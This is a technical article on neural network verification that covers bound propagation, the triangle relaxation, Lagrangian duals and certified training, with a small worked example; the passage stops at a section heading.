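# Lagrangian dual methods and linear bound propagation in neural network verification

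## The verification problem and how it is relaxed

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a given region, not just the ones tested. The standard example asks whether an image classifier can be made to change its label for a correctly classified image when each pixel may change by at most a small amount ε. A proof that it can't is a certificate of robustness for that image. Other properties also concern every input in a region. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One of the properties they proved is that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

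Most verifiers produce a certificate by computing a lower bound on a number that must stay positive. One family of methods, bound propagation, pushes linear functions backward through the network until they depend only on the input. Another attaches Lagrange multipliers, which are weights on violations of the network's equations, and searches for multipliers that tighten the bound. The two approaches often give the same bound despite looking quite different, so much research since 2018 has examined when the multipliers improve it.

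### Why attacks cannot certify

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that testing a network on many inputs leaves infinitely many others untested. Even carefully chosen test inputs can miss errors. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a small digit-recognition network with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most damages the classification. They used 200 steps and 10 random restarts. The network still classified the worst image the attack found within ε = 0.1 as an eight, but an exhaustive search found an image within the same distance that the network classifies as a two.

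The margin is the quantity that must stay positive. For a classifier, it is the true class's score minus a rival's. The margin at any input an attack tries is an upper bound on the smallest margin in the region, but a certificate needs a lower bound, which no number of attacks can supply. This limitation matters for AI safety because a single rare input on which a capable system fails badly can do harm that good average behaviour does not undo.

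### The margin as a minimum

A feedforward network alternates linear maps with a simple nonlinear function applied to each neuron separately. The usual choice is the ReLU, relu(z) = max(z, 0). Write y₀ = x for the input and X for the region of allowed inputs. Each hidden layer k = 1, …, m then computes

zₖ = Wₖyₖ₋₁ + bₖ and yₖ = relu(zₖ),

where Wₖ is a matrix of weights and bₖ a vector of constants. The entries of zₖ are the pre-activations, the numbers that the neurons receive before the ReLU acts. The margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer, and the verification problem is

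minimise cᵀyₘ + c₀ over x in X, subject to the layer equations above.

The property holds if the minimum, p*, is positive, and if p* is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. A classifier with ten classes gives nine such problems for each image, one for each other class. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows that this form also covers any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs joined by "and" and "or", since adding a few layers that take maxima turns the combination into a single scalar margin.

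A network small enough to solve by hand makes it easier to compare bounds. It has one input x in [-1, 1] and one hidden layer of three neurons, with pre-activations

z1 = x, z2 = 1 - 2x, z3 = -x,

and its margin is f = relu(z1) + relu(z2) - relu(z3). For x between -1 and 0 the first ReLU outputs zero, which leaves f = (1 - 2x) - (-x) = 1 - x. For x between 0 and 0.5 the third outputs zero instead, and f = x + (1 - 2x), which is again 1 - x. From 0.5 upward only the first is active and f = x. The margin therefore falls from 2 at the left end to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and climbs back to 1. Its true minimum is 0.5, so the property holds, and a verifier proves it by finding any valid lower bound above zero.

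### What makes the exact problem hard

The ReLU equations make the problem NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Without these equations, it would be a linear program, the minimisation of a linear function under linear equations and inequalities, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time.

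Katz and colleagues argued this by translating logical formulas into networks. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, an "or" of three terms, is true. With true as 1 and false as 0, the expression 1 - relu(1 - q₁ - q₂ - q₃) equals 1 when at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum of these expressions over all clauses can equal the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the proof. One gap was in the claim that a counterexample can be checked quickly, since nobody had shown that a counterexample with a short description exists. Sälzer and Lange guess which of its two linear pieces each ReLU uses, instead of guessing the counterexample itself. This leaves a linear program, and linear programs have solutions of bounded size.

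It also follows from their argument that verification takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is fixed, because the number of possible guesses is then fixed too. Limiting depth alone is not enough, since verification is already hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Exact verification remains hard even when the network has few inputs. A network with d inputs and m hidden layers of w neurons has on the order of w^(m·d) regions on which it is linear, and a naive algorithm can enumerate them all. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this enumeration is essentially the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. The paper also shows that approximating the largest output of such a network within any multiplicative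 factor is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm is unlikely to give a bound within a guaranteed ratio of the true maximum.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that a little random noise in the weights does not remove the worst-case hardness of exact verification. An adversary picks the network, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ then perturbs every weight. Under a standard complexity assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on all such networks. The theorem concerns the worst starting network and leaves open how hard typical trained networks are to verify.

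### Intermediate bounds

A verifier that does not compute the exact minimum usually starts by bounding the pre-activation z of each hidden neuron, finding numbers l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the region. Bunel and colleagues call these intermediate bounds. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns z unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it returns zero. In both cases the neuron is linear over the whole region, so only unstable neurons, where l < 0 < u, need to be approximated.

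Interval bound propagation obtains these limits with the least computation. Suppose the outputs of one layer lie in a box with centre μ and half-widths r. After the next linear map, the centre is Wμ + b and the half-widths are |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The lower limit l is the centre minus the half-width, and the upper limit u is the centre plus the half-width. The ReLU is non-decreasing, so applying it to l and u gives the box for the layer's outputs, and the procedure repeats for the next layer. Gowal and colleagues put the total computation at about two ordinary evaluations of the network.

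In the running example, z1 and z3 lie in [-1, 1] and z2 lies in [-1, 3]. All three neurons are unstable, and their outputs lie in [0, 1], [0, 3] and [0, 1]. The smallest margin these intervals allow is 0 + 0 - 1 = -1, which is far below the true minimum of 0.5 and useless as a certificate. The bound is loose because the box lets the three outputs vary independently, although they all depend on the same x. A margin of -1 would need a first output of 0, which requires x ≤ 0, a second output of 0, which requires x ≥ 0.5, and a third output of 1, which requires x = -1, and no input meets all three conditions.

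How tight interval bounds are depends on the network. Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers on the interval bound, which made the bound tight for those networks. In 2018 this method lowered the best verified error (the share of test images without a certificate) on the MNIST digits from 3.67% to 2.23% at ε = 0.1. Interval bounds are often loose on networks that were not trained this way.

Treating each hidden neuron as an output gives better limits. The pre-activation z of a neuron in layer k is the output of a smaller network made up of the layers before it, so any method that bounds the margin from below can also bound z from below. Running the same method on -z gives the upper limit. The layers must be processed from first to last, because the relaxation of each layer uses the limits of the layers before it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) observe in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier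 to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that practical networks can have millions of neurons and therefore millions of these subproblems. Speed therefore matters as much as tightness. In the first hidden layer, intervals are already exact when the input region is a box, since each pre-activation is a linear function of the input. The limits in the running example therefore cannot be improved, and any tighter bound on its margin has to come from a better treatment of the ReLUs.

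### The triangle relaxation

Between l and u the graph of a ReLU is a bent line with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains it is the triangle with those corners. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, described it for verification by three inequalities on the neuron's output y:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l)

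The first two hold for any ReLU. The third is the line that joins the two ends of the graph, and it depends on the intermediate bounds. Its largest error is at z = 0, where it allows an output of -ul/(u - l) although the true output is zero. This error is 0.5 for the first and third neurons of the running example and 0.75 for the second. Tighter intermediate bounds shrink the triangle, and its area becomes zero once either bound reaches zero.

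Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation turns the verification problem into a linear program if the input region is a box or another polytope. All neuron values that the network can produce satisfy the relaxed constraints, so the program minimises over a larger set and its optimum, the single-neuron LP bound, cannot exceed p*. If this bound is positive, the property holds. Otherwise, the minimising point may be a real counterexample, or it may combine neuron outputs that no input produces. Although each triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of its own neuron, the triangles together are generally not the tightest convex relaxation of the network, because each is constructed without considering the other neurons.

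Ehlers also used the linear program to narrow the limits on each neuron's value. He started from interval limits, then minimised and maximised the value under the relaxed constraints. The new limits gave narrower triangles, and the process can be repeated. Each round requires two linear programs per neuron. Solving them becomes the bottleneck on large networks, so it is useful to look for lower bounds that do not require solving any of them to optimality.

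### Lagrange multipliers and weak duality

Lagrange multipliers provide such bounds. Take any problem of the form: minimise F(v) over v in a simple set D, subject to g(v) ≤ 0 and h(v) = 0. Give each constraint a price, λ ≥ 0 for the inequalities and μ of either sign for the equations, and move the constraints into the objective:

L(v, λ, μ) = F(v) + λᵀg(v) + μᵀh(v).

The dual function d(λ, μ) is the minimum of L over all v in D, with no other constraints. Weak duality means that d(λ, μ) ≤ p* for every admissible λ and μ. To prove this, let v* be a point that satisfies the constraints and attains p*.

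d(λ, μ) ≤ L(v*, λ, μ), because d is the minimum over all of D and v* lies in D.

L(v*, λ, μ) = p* + λᵀg(v*) + 0 ≤ p*, because λ ≥ 0 and g(v*) ≤ 0.

A small example shows how the bound depends on the multiplier λ. The minimum of v² subject to v ≥ 1 is 1. With the constraint written as 1 - v ≤ 0, the Lagrangian is v² + λ(1 - v). Its minimum over v is at v = λ/2, so the dual function is λ - λ²/4. Setting λ = 1 gives a lower bound of 0.75, λ = 2 gives exactly 1, and λ = 6 gives -3, which is loose but still valid.

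The argument does not use convexity, so a verifier can apply multipliers either to the relaxed problem, with its triangle constraints, or directly to the exact problem, with its ReLU equations. Salman and colleagues write out both versions and prove that for ReLU networks the best multipliers give the same bound in both. The verifier can also stop improving the multipliers at any point and keep the bound it has, provided that it has computed the inner minimum exactly or bounded it from below. Ordinary minimisation of the relaxed problem does not allow this, because a run stopped early gives a value above the optimum, which is not a valid lower bound.

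### Complete verifiers and branch and bound

All the methods so far are sound, meaning they certify a property only if it holds. They are also incomplete, because they may have to return "unknown" when the bound is negative. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves or refutes every property. One way to build one is to give each unstable neuron a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and to require y ≤ uδ and y ≤ z - l(1 - δ) as well as y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. The neuron is off when δ = 0 and outputs z when δ = 1. A general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programs can then search for the exact minimum. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it gives back the third inequality of the triangle.

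Branch and bound reaches completeness by repeated splitting. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. At each step, it removes a subproblem from the list, splits it into parts and computes a lower bound on the margin in each part. It discards the parts with a positive bound and returns the others to the list. The search ends when the list is empty or a tested input has a negative margin. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex and Ehlers's Planet, are special cases of this scheme with different choices of split and bound.

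Verifiers commonly split in one of two ways. They can halve the range of one input coordinate, which tightens the bounds throughout the network and works well when there are few inputs. Or they can pick an unstable neuron and treat z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases, in each of which that ReLU is linear. Bunel and colleagues favoured the second kind for image networks, where no single pixel matters much, and chose the neuron by quickly estimating how much the split would raise the bound. Once every neuron has a fixed sign, the linear program is exact, so the search must end, though in the worst case n unstable neurons lead to 2ⁿ cases. In the running example, three of the eight sign patterns together cover the whole input range, and the other five are empty or contain only the point x = 0.

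Even interval arithmetic can verify the running example with enough splits. Cutting the input range at x = 0 raises the lower bound from -1 to 0 on both halves. Further cuts at -0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 leave five pieces, with lower bounds of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 from left to right, which proves the property. With hundreds of inputs there would be far too many pieces, so the bound on each piece has to be tighter. Recomputing the intermediate bounds after a split helps tighten it but takes more computation. Bunel and colleagues found that recomputing them for only some of the layers was enough on some problems.

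## 2018: bounding a network by propagating linear functions backward

Unlike interval arithmetic, linear bound propagation tracks how the neurons depend on their shared input. It bounds each neuron by linear functions of the neurons before it, then eliminates the layers one at a time until only a linear function of the input remains. Several groups published versions of the method between late 2017 and early 2019. Most derived it from lines that bound the graph of the ReLU above and below. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, derived the same computation from Lagrange multipliers.

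### The backward pass

Between the intermediate bounds l and u, an unstable ReLU lies below the line u(z - l)/(u - l), the top side of the triangle. It lies above any line sz with slope s between 0 and 1, because relu(z) is at least 0 and at least z, and therefore at least any weighted average of the two. For a stable neuron, both lines coincide with the ReLU.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, derived a bound on the output from such lines. For the margin cᵀyₘ + c₀, the computation runs as follows:

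1. Start at the last hidden layer, k = m, with coefficients a = c on its outputs and the constant d = c₀.
2. Replace each output yⱼ of layer k by a line in its pre-activation zⱼ. If the coefficient aⱼ is positive or zero, use the lower line. If it is negative, use the upper line. The coefficient on zⱼ is then âⱼ, which is aⱼ times the slope of the line. An upper line also has an intercept, -ul/(u - l), so add aⱼ times this intercept to d.
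3. Substitute zₖ = Wₖyₖ₋₁ + bₖ. The coefficients on the outputs of the layer before are a = Wₖᵀâ, and d grows by âᵀbₖ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for layer k - 1, and so on down to the first layer. What remains is a function aᵀx + d that lies below the margin for every input in the region.
5. Minimise this function over the region.

The sign rule in step 2 keeps the bound valid. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so a lower bound on the whole sum requires an upper bound on each output with a negative coefficient. Step 2 is the only step that relaxes the network, because step 3 substitutes an exact equation.

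The last step, minimizing the linear function aᵀx + d over the input region, needs no solver. If each input coordinate may differ from a centre x₀ by at most ε, the minimum occurs with every coordinate at whichever end of its range lowers the function. This minimum is aᵀx₀ - ε‖a‖₁ + d, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If the region instead limits the p-norm of the change to ε, the q-norm of a replaces ‖a‖₁, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) still uses the same backward substitution and formula.

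The running example has one hidden layer, so steps 2 and 3 happen once. The coefficients on its three outputs are 1, 1 and -1. The first two neurons therefore get lower lines and the third gets its upper line, (z3 + 1)/2. With lower slopes of 1/2 and 3/4, which are the slopes of the first two neurons' upper lines, the result is

f ≥ ½x + ¾(1 - 2x) - ½(-x + 1) = ¼ - ½x.

This function has its minimum, -0.25, at x = 1. The interval bound was -1, and the true minimum is 0.5. The improvement over the interval bound comes entirely from adding the three terms before minimising. Their separate minimums are -0.5, -0.75 and -1, which add up to -2.25. That is worse than the interval bound because the sloped lower lines fall below zero where the ReLU does not.

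### What the bounds cost

One backward pass multiplies a vector by each weight matrix once, so bounding one margin takes about as much work as evaluating the network, on the order of mn² operations for m layers of n neurons each. But step 2 needs intermediate bounds for every hidden neuron, which the verifier computes by running the same pass from each neuron in turn, layer by layer.

These extra passes account for most of the computation. Bounding all n neurons of a layer at once turns the vector into a matrix with n rows. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) gives the work for a network of m layers as order mn³ for the last layer and m²n³ for all layers. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the total work by four, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight.

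The passes resemble backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, but they require much more computation. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) attributes much of the difference to where they start. Backpropagation usually starts only from the last layer, which has few neurons, while bound propagation starts from every layer, including convolutional layers in the middle of the network that can have orders of magnitude more neurons. Wong and Kolter wrote that running a separate pass for each unstable neuron scaled worse than any other part of their method, and they considered networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, out of reach without further approximations.

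Even so, the method was far faster than solving linear programs. Weng and colleagues compared the two by the largest ε that each could certify, which they found by binary search because the intermediate bounds change with ε. On a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, their algorithm, Fast-Lin, certified an average ε of 0.031 over 100 images, while a method based on linear programs certified 0.034. Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds per image and the linear programs took 20.8, so Fast-Lin was about 130 times faster but certified a distance 9% smaller.

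Neither figure shows how far the bounds were from the true distance. On that network the best attack needed an average change of 0.129, four times what Fast-Lin certified, and the true distance lay in between. On a network with only 20 neurons per layer, Reluplex could compute the exact distance, which averaged 0.078, while Fast-Lin certified 0.031 and the linear programs 0.032. Most of the gap on this small network therefore came from the triangle relaxation, and avoiding a linear program added little.

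### Choosing the lower line

The bounds l and u determine the upper line, since no other line above the graph is as tight at both ends. The slope s of the lower line can be chosen freely for each unstable neuron, and the 2018 methods differ mainly in how they choose it.

Fast-Lin sets s = u/(u - l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, uses the same pair of lines. Together with the limits l and u, they enclose the ReLU in a parallelogram, where Ehlers used a triangle. Parallel lines give somewhat looser bounds but save computation. Because their slopes are equal, the sign of a coefficient affects only the constant d, and the same matrix product can be used for both the lower and the upper bound on a neuron.

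Zhang and colleagues gave up this saving in their method, CROWN, and chose the lower line with the least area between it and the ReLU. The gap between the ReLU and the line sz has area (1 - s)u²/2 to the right of zero and sl²/2 to the left. The total is linear in s, so it is smallest at s = 0 or s = 1. CROWN uses slope 1 if u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this choice raised the average certified ε from Fast-Lin's 0.00134 to 0.00169, a gain of 26%, and the time per image from 9 to 17 seconds.

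CROWN also handles smooth nonlinearities such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. These curves bend upward to the left of zero and downward to the right. If the interval lies entirely to the right of zero, the chord joining the ends of the curve over that interval is a valid lower line, and any tangent is a valid upper line. If the interval lies entirely to the left, the chord is the upper line and any tangent is a valid lower line. If the interval contains zero, both lines are tangents that pass through an end of the curve. The rest of the backward pass does not change. Zhang and colleagues measured about 20% more computing time than for ReLU networks.

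Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced DeepPoly in *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* (2019). It comes from abstract interpretation, a program-analysis technique that runs a program on simply described sets of values instead of single values. For each neuron, DeepPoly stores an interval and two linear bounds in terms of earlier neurons. It eliminates the earlier neurons by a procedure called back-substitution. According to *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025), the sign of each weight determines whether back-substitution uses a neuron's lower or upper bound, as in step 2. Like CROWN, DeepPoly does not require the lower line to be parallel to the upper one. *ConstraintFlow* (2024), which introduces a language for writing such analyses, gives a version of DeepPoly's rule for unstable ReLUs in which the lower line is always zero.

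The table compares these choices on the running example and on a simpler network whose margin is relu(x), with x between -1 and 1 in both.

| Lower line of an unstable neuron | Method | Running example | Margin relu(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intervals only) | Interval bound propagation | -1 | 0 |
| Slope u/(u - l) | Fast-Lin, DeepZ | -0.25 | -0.5 |
| Slope 1 if u ≥ -l, otherwise 0 | CROWN | 0 | -1 |
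| Slope 0 | A version of DeepPoly | -1 | 0 |
| True minimum | | 0.5 | 0 |

CROWN gives the best bound in the running example, but that bound is 0, which does not prove that the margin is positive. For the margin relu(x), CROWN gives the worst bound, while plain intervals are exact. Minimizing the area is sensible for a single neuron, but the final bound depends only on the gap at the input where the propagated function is smallest. In the running example that input is x = 1, where slope 1 is exact for the first neuron, whose pre-activation is 1, and has an error of 1 for the second, whose pre-activation is -1. Fast-Lin's slopes have errors of 0.5 and 0.75 at the same input. For the margin relu(x), the propagated function is smallest at x = -1, where slope 1 has its largest error.

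No fixed rule for the slopes is therefore best on every network, and later verifiers optimise the slopes. A verifier can also compute an interval bound alongside the propagated one and keep the larger, since both are valid. On deeper networks, interval bounds are usually much looser unless training has made them tight. Wong and Kolter illustrated this on a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. For a small input region, the first output ranged from 1.81 to 1.85. Their relaxation closely matched the true set of outputs, while interval bounds gave a range of -11.68 to 13.47.

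### The same pass from Lagrange multipliers

Wong and Kolter took the dual of the linear program built from the triangle relaxations. Each layer equation gets a multiplier that can be positive or negative. Each unstable neuron gets three non-negative multipliers, one for each side of its triangle: μ for y ≥ 0, τ for y ≥ z, and λ for the top side, written as (u - l)y - uz + ul ≤ 0.

Their program sets no separate limits on the hidden variables, so the inner minimum over these variables is minus infinity unless all their coefficients cancel. This requirement determines the multipliers from the last layer back to the first. Suppose that the objective and the later layers together put a coefficient a on a neuron's output y. The terms in y cancel when

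a = μ + τ - (u - l)λ,

and the coefficient that then falls on the pre-activation z is τ - uλ. The layer equation carries this coefficient back to the outputs of the layer before, through the same multiplication by Wᵀ as in step 3.

A point of the triangle can lie on both the top side and a lower side only at a corner, so Wong and Kolter concluded that at an optimum either λ is zero or both μ and τ are. If a is positive, then λ = 0, and μ and τ sum to a. The coefficient on z is τ, which can be sa for any slope s between 0 and 1. If a is negative, then λ = -a/(u - l), and the coefficient on z is a times u/(u - l), the slope of the upper line. The cancellation conditions therefore give step 2 of the backward pass, including its sign rule.

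In the running example, slope 1/2 for the first neuron corresponds to μ = τ = 1/2. Slope 3/4 for the second corresponds to μ = 1/4 and τ = 3/4, and the third neuron has λ = 1/2. The Lagrangian is then

(y1 + y2 - y3) - ½y1 + ½(z1 - y1) - ¼y2 + ¾(z2 - y2) + ½(2y3 - z3 - 1).

All the y terms cancel, leaving ½z1 + ¾z2 - ½z3 - ½. In terms of x, this is ¼ - ½x, the same function that the lines gave, so the bound is again -0.25.

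Wong and Kolter called the computation a "dual network" because it looks like backpropagation through a slightly modified copy of the original network. Each unstable neuron has one free parameter, and by weak duality any value between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. Choosing all the parameters optimally would recover the single-neuron LP bound. Wong and Kolter instead set each one to u/(u - l), which makes the backward pass linear. They also supported this choice with a second derivation of the dual, where u/(u - l) is the largest slope that adds no extra term to the bound.

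This is Fast-Lin's slope. Weng and colleagues, who had chosen parallel lines purely for speed, noticed that their routine for computing intermediate bounds was the same as Wong and Kolter's. Salman and colleagues later gave a formula that turns any choice of slopes, including CROWN's, into multipliers. The multipliers of 2018 therefore provided a second proof that the bound was valid, without tightening it. They also showed that the slopes were variables of a maximisation problem that nobody was yet solving.

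### Training on the propagated bound

Wong and Kolter wanted a fast bound mainly to use in training networks. For each training image, they computed a lower bound on the margin against every other class and put these bounds into the usual loss function in place of the actual score differences. This gives an upper limit on the loss that any allowed change to the image can cause. Every step, including the intermediate bounds, is differentiable, so ordinary gradient methods can reduce this limit.

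They trained a convolutional network on MNIST in this way with ε = 0.1. Its verified error was 5.82%, and an attack using projected gradient descent, which gives a lower limit on the true error under attack, caused errors on 4.11% of the test images. For a network of the same design with ordinary training, the bound certified none of the test images, and the attack caused errors on 82%. The new training raised the error on unchanged images from 1.07% to 1.80% on MNIST, and from 9.36% to 21.73% on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures. Training on MNIST took about five hours on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

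Training also made the bound tighter. Few neurons in the trained digit network were unstable, and almost none in its third hidden layer were. With so few unstable neurons, the fixed slopes gave nearly the same bound as solving the linear program exactly, which was not the case for networks with random weights or ordinary training.

However, a tighter bound did not guarantee a better trained network. Later in 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained with simpler interval bounds and achieved less than half of Wong and Kolter's verified error on MNIST at the same ε. Salman and colleagues cite this result as evidence that a limit on how tight relaxations can be need not limit certified training.

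## 2018: the Lagrangian dual of the exact problem

Wong and Kolter relaxed the network before introducing multipliers. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) instead attached multipliers to the exact equations, including the true nonlinearity. They also searched for good multipliers, whereas Wong and Kolter had set them by a fixed formula.

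### Pricing the exact equations

Write σ for the nonlinearity, which may be the ReLU or another function. The multipliers μₖ put a price on violating the linear equations of layer k, and λₖ on violating its activation equations. Dvijotham and colleagues maximise the violation of a property. Restated as a minimisation of the margin, their Lagrangian is

L = cᵀyₘ + c₀ + Σₖ μₖᵀ(zₖ - Wₖyₖ₋₁ - bₖ) + Σₖ λₖᵀ(yₖ - σ(zₖ)).

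Since all the constraints are equations, the multipliers can have either sign. The dual function d(μ, λ) is the minimum of L over all inputs x in X, pre-activations z between their intermediate bounds l and u, and outputs y between σ(l) and σ(u). By weak duality, d(μ, λ) never exceeds the true minimum p*.

The boxes for z and y change the dual but leave the exact problem the same, because every allowed input already produces values inside them. Wong and Kolter's program had no such boxes, so its multipliers had to satisfy the cancellation conditions. With the boxes, the inner minimum is finite for any multipliers, so the search for the best ones has no constraints.

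### Why the inner minimum is easy

For fixed multipliers, L is a sum of terms that each involve the input or a single hidden variable. The minimum therefore splits into small independent problems:

- For each hidden neuron's pre-activation, minimise μz - λσ(z) over z in [l, u].
- For each output y of a layer before the last hidden one, minimise a linear function whose coefficient is the corresponding entry of λₖ - Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁. The minimum is at the lower end of the box if the coefficient is positive and at the upper end if it is negative.
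- For the input, minimise -μ₁ᵀW₁x over X.

The dual function is the sum of these minimums and the constants c₀ - Σₖ μₖᵀbₖ. The outputs of the last hidden layer have coefficients c + λₘ. Dvijotham and colleagues set λₘ = -c, which makes these coefficients zero.

For an unstable ReLU, μz - λrelu(z) is linear on each side of zero, so its minimum over [l, u] occurs at l, 0 or u, where its values are μl, 0 and (μ - λ)u. The verifier takes the smallest of the three. For a stable neuron, the function is linear over the whole interval, so the verifier only needs to check the two endpoints.

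### The running example

The margin is relu(z1) + relu(z2) - relu(z3), so λ = (-1, -1, 1). This leaves four terms to minimise separately:

- relu(z1) + μ1z1 over [-1, 1]
- relu(z2) + μ2z2 over [-1, 3]
- -relu(z3) + μ3z3 over [-1, 1]
- -μ1x - μ2(1 - 2x) + μ3x over [-1, 1]

The last term combines the input with the constant. The table gives the minimum of each term for three choices of μ.

| μ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Input | Bound |
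|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | -1 | 0 | -1 |
| (-1, -1, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (-1, -3/4, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | -0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With μ = 0 the bound is the interval bound, -1, since nothing connects the neurons to the input.

For μ = (-1, -1, 1/2), the first neuron's term is relu(z1) - z1, which equals 1, 0 and 0 at the points -1, 0 and 1. The second neuron's term takes the same values at -1, 0 and 3. The third neuron's term equals -0.5, 0 and -0.5. The input term is x + (1 - 2x) + ½x = 1 - ½x, and its minimum is 0.5, at x = 1. The four minima sum to 0 + 0 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0, which is CROWN's bound.

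*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) explains this agreement by showing that one backward pass through a ReLU network converts any propagated bound into multipliers that give the same bound. The pass starts from λₘ = -c. It multiplies each λ by the slope of the line that bound propagation used for that neuron, which gives μₖ, and then sets λₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀμₖ for the layer before. In the example, CROWN's slopes of 1, 1 and 1/2 give the second row of the table. The search can therefore start from CROWN's bound and keep it if it finds nothing better.

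Changing μ2 from -1 to -3/4 improves the bound. The second neuron's term becomes relu(z2) - ¾z2, with values 0.75, 0 and 0.75, so its minimum is still 0. The input term becomes x + ¾(1 - 2x) + ½x, which simplifies to 0.75. The bound is now 0.25, which proves the property without splitting. Bound propagation with lower slopes 1 and 3/4 would also give 0.25, but none of the fixed rules from 2018 produces that pair.

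### Improving the multipliers

For any fixed values of the variables, L is linear in the multipliers. The dual function is the pointwise minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave and every local maximum is global. It has corners at multipliers where the minimising point jumps from one value to another. The gradient does not exist there, so Dvijotham and colleagues use a subgradient method, which needs only one of the minimising points.

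Each step first solves the small problems above. It then changes μₖ in proportion to zₖ - Wₖyₖ₋₁ - bₖ and λₖ in proportion to yₖ - σ(zₖ), both evaluated at the minimising point. These differences measure how far the point violates each equation, so after the update the same violation adds more to the Lagrangian.

In the running example, suppose a step starts from CROWN's multipliers, (-1, -1, 1/2). The input term is minimized at x = 1, where the network's pre-activations are 1, -1 and -1. The neuron terms are minimized at z1 = 1, z2 = 0 and z3 = -1, though other points tie. Only the second equation is violated, by 0 - (-1) = 1. A step of size 1/4 raises μ2 to -3/4 and the bound to 0.25, but a step of size 1 raises μ2 to 0 and lowers the bound to -2. Because a step can make the bound worse, the verifier should keep the best bound found so far.

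In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) ran the method as a baseline for a dual with fewer multipliers. They used Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step for each variable, and reduced the step size linearly over the run, which worked better than a constant step size or the other schedules they tried. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the method gave tighter bounds than Wong and Kolter's single pass but took longer.

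Dvijotham and colleagues call their method "anytime" because the verifier can stop after any step and keep a valid bound. The verifier can also use this property to tighten intermediate bounds. It can start from interval bounds, run a few steps of the same method on each hidden neuron to narrow them, and then bound the margin again with the narrower intervals.

### Other nonlinearities and other properties

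The nonlinearity enters the dual only through the minimum of μz - λσ(z) on an interval. For the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the derivative of this expression is zero when μ = λσ(z)(1 - σ(z)). The product σ(z)(1 - σ(z)) lies between 0 and 1/4, and at most two points satisfy the equation if λ is not zero. The verifier compares the expression's values at any such points in the interval and at the interval's two ends. The hyperbolic tangent works the same way. Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several numbers, needs a separate one-dimensional search for each number that could be the largest. For other functions, the verifier can cut the interval into short pieces and bound μz and -λσ(z) separately on each, with an error that shrinks to zero as the pieces get shorter.

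The input region can be any bounded set, convex or not, over which a linear function is easy to minimise. If an attacker can change at most k pixels, for example, the verifier finds how much each pixel could lower the linear function and adds up the k largest reductions. The property being verified can be any finite set of linear inequalities on the output, such as monotonicity, which requires that the output never fall when the inputs rise from a given starting point.

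Dvijotham and colleagues also identified cases where verification is easy without the dual. For a network with one hidden layer and a smooth nonlinearity, a simple iteration finds the exact worst input if the region is a small enough ball in the 2-norm. For larger balls, a quadratic approximation has an error of at most a constant times ε³. They noted that these results need strong assumptions and do not apply directly to most practical networks.

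### The experiments of 2018

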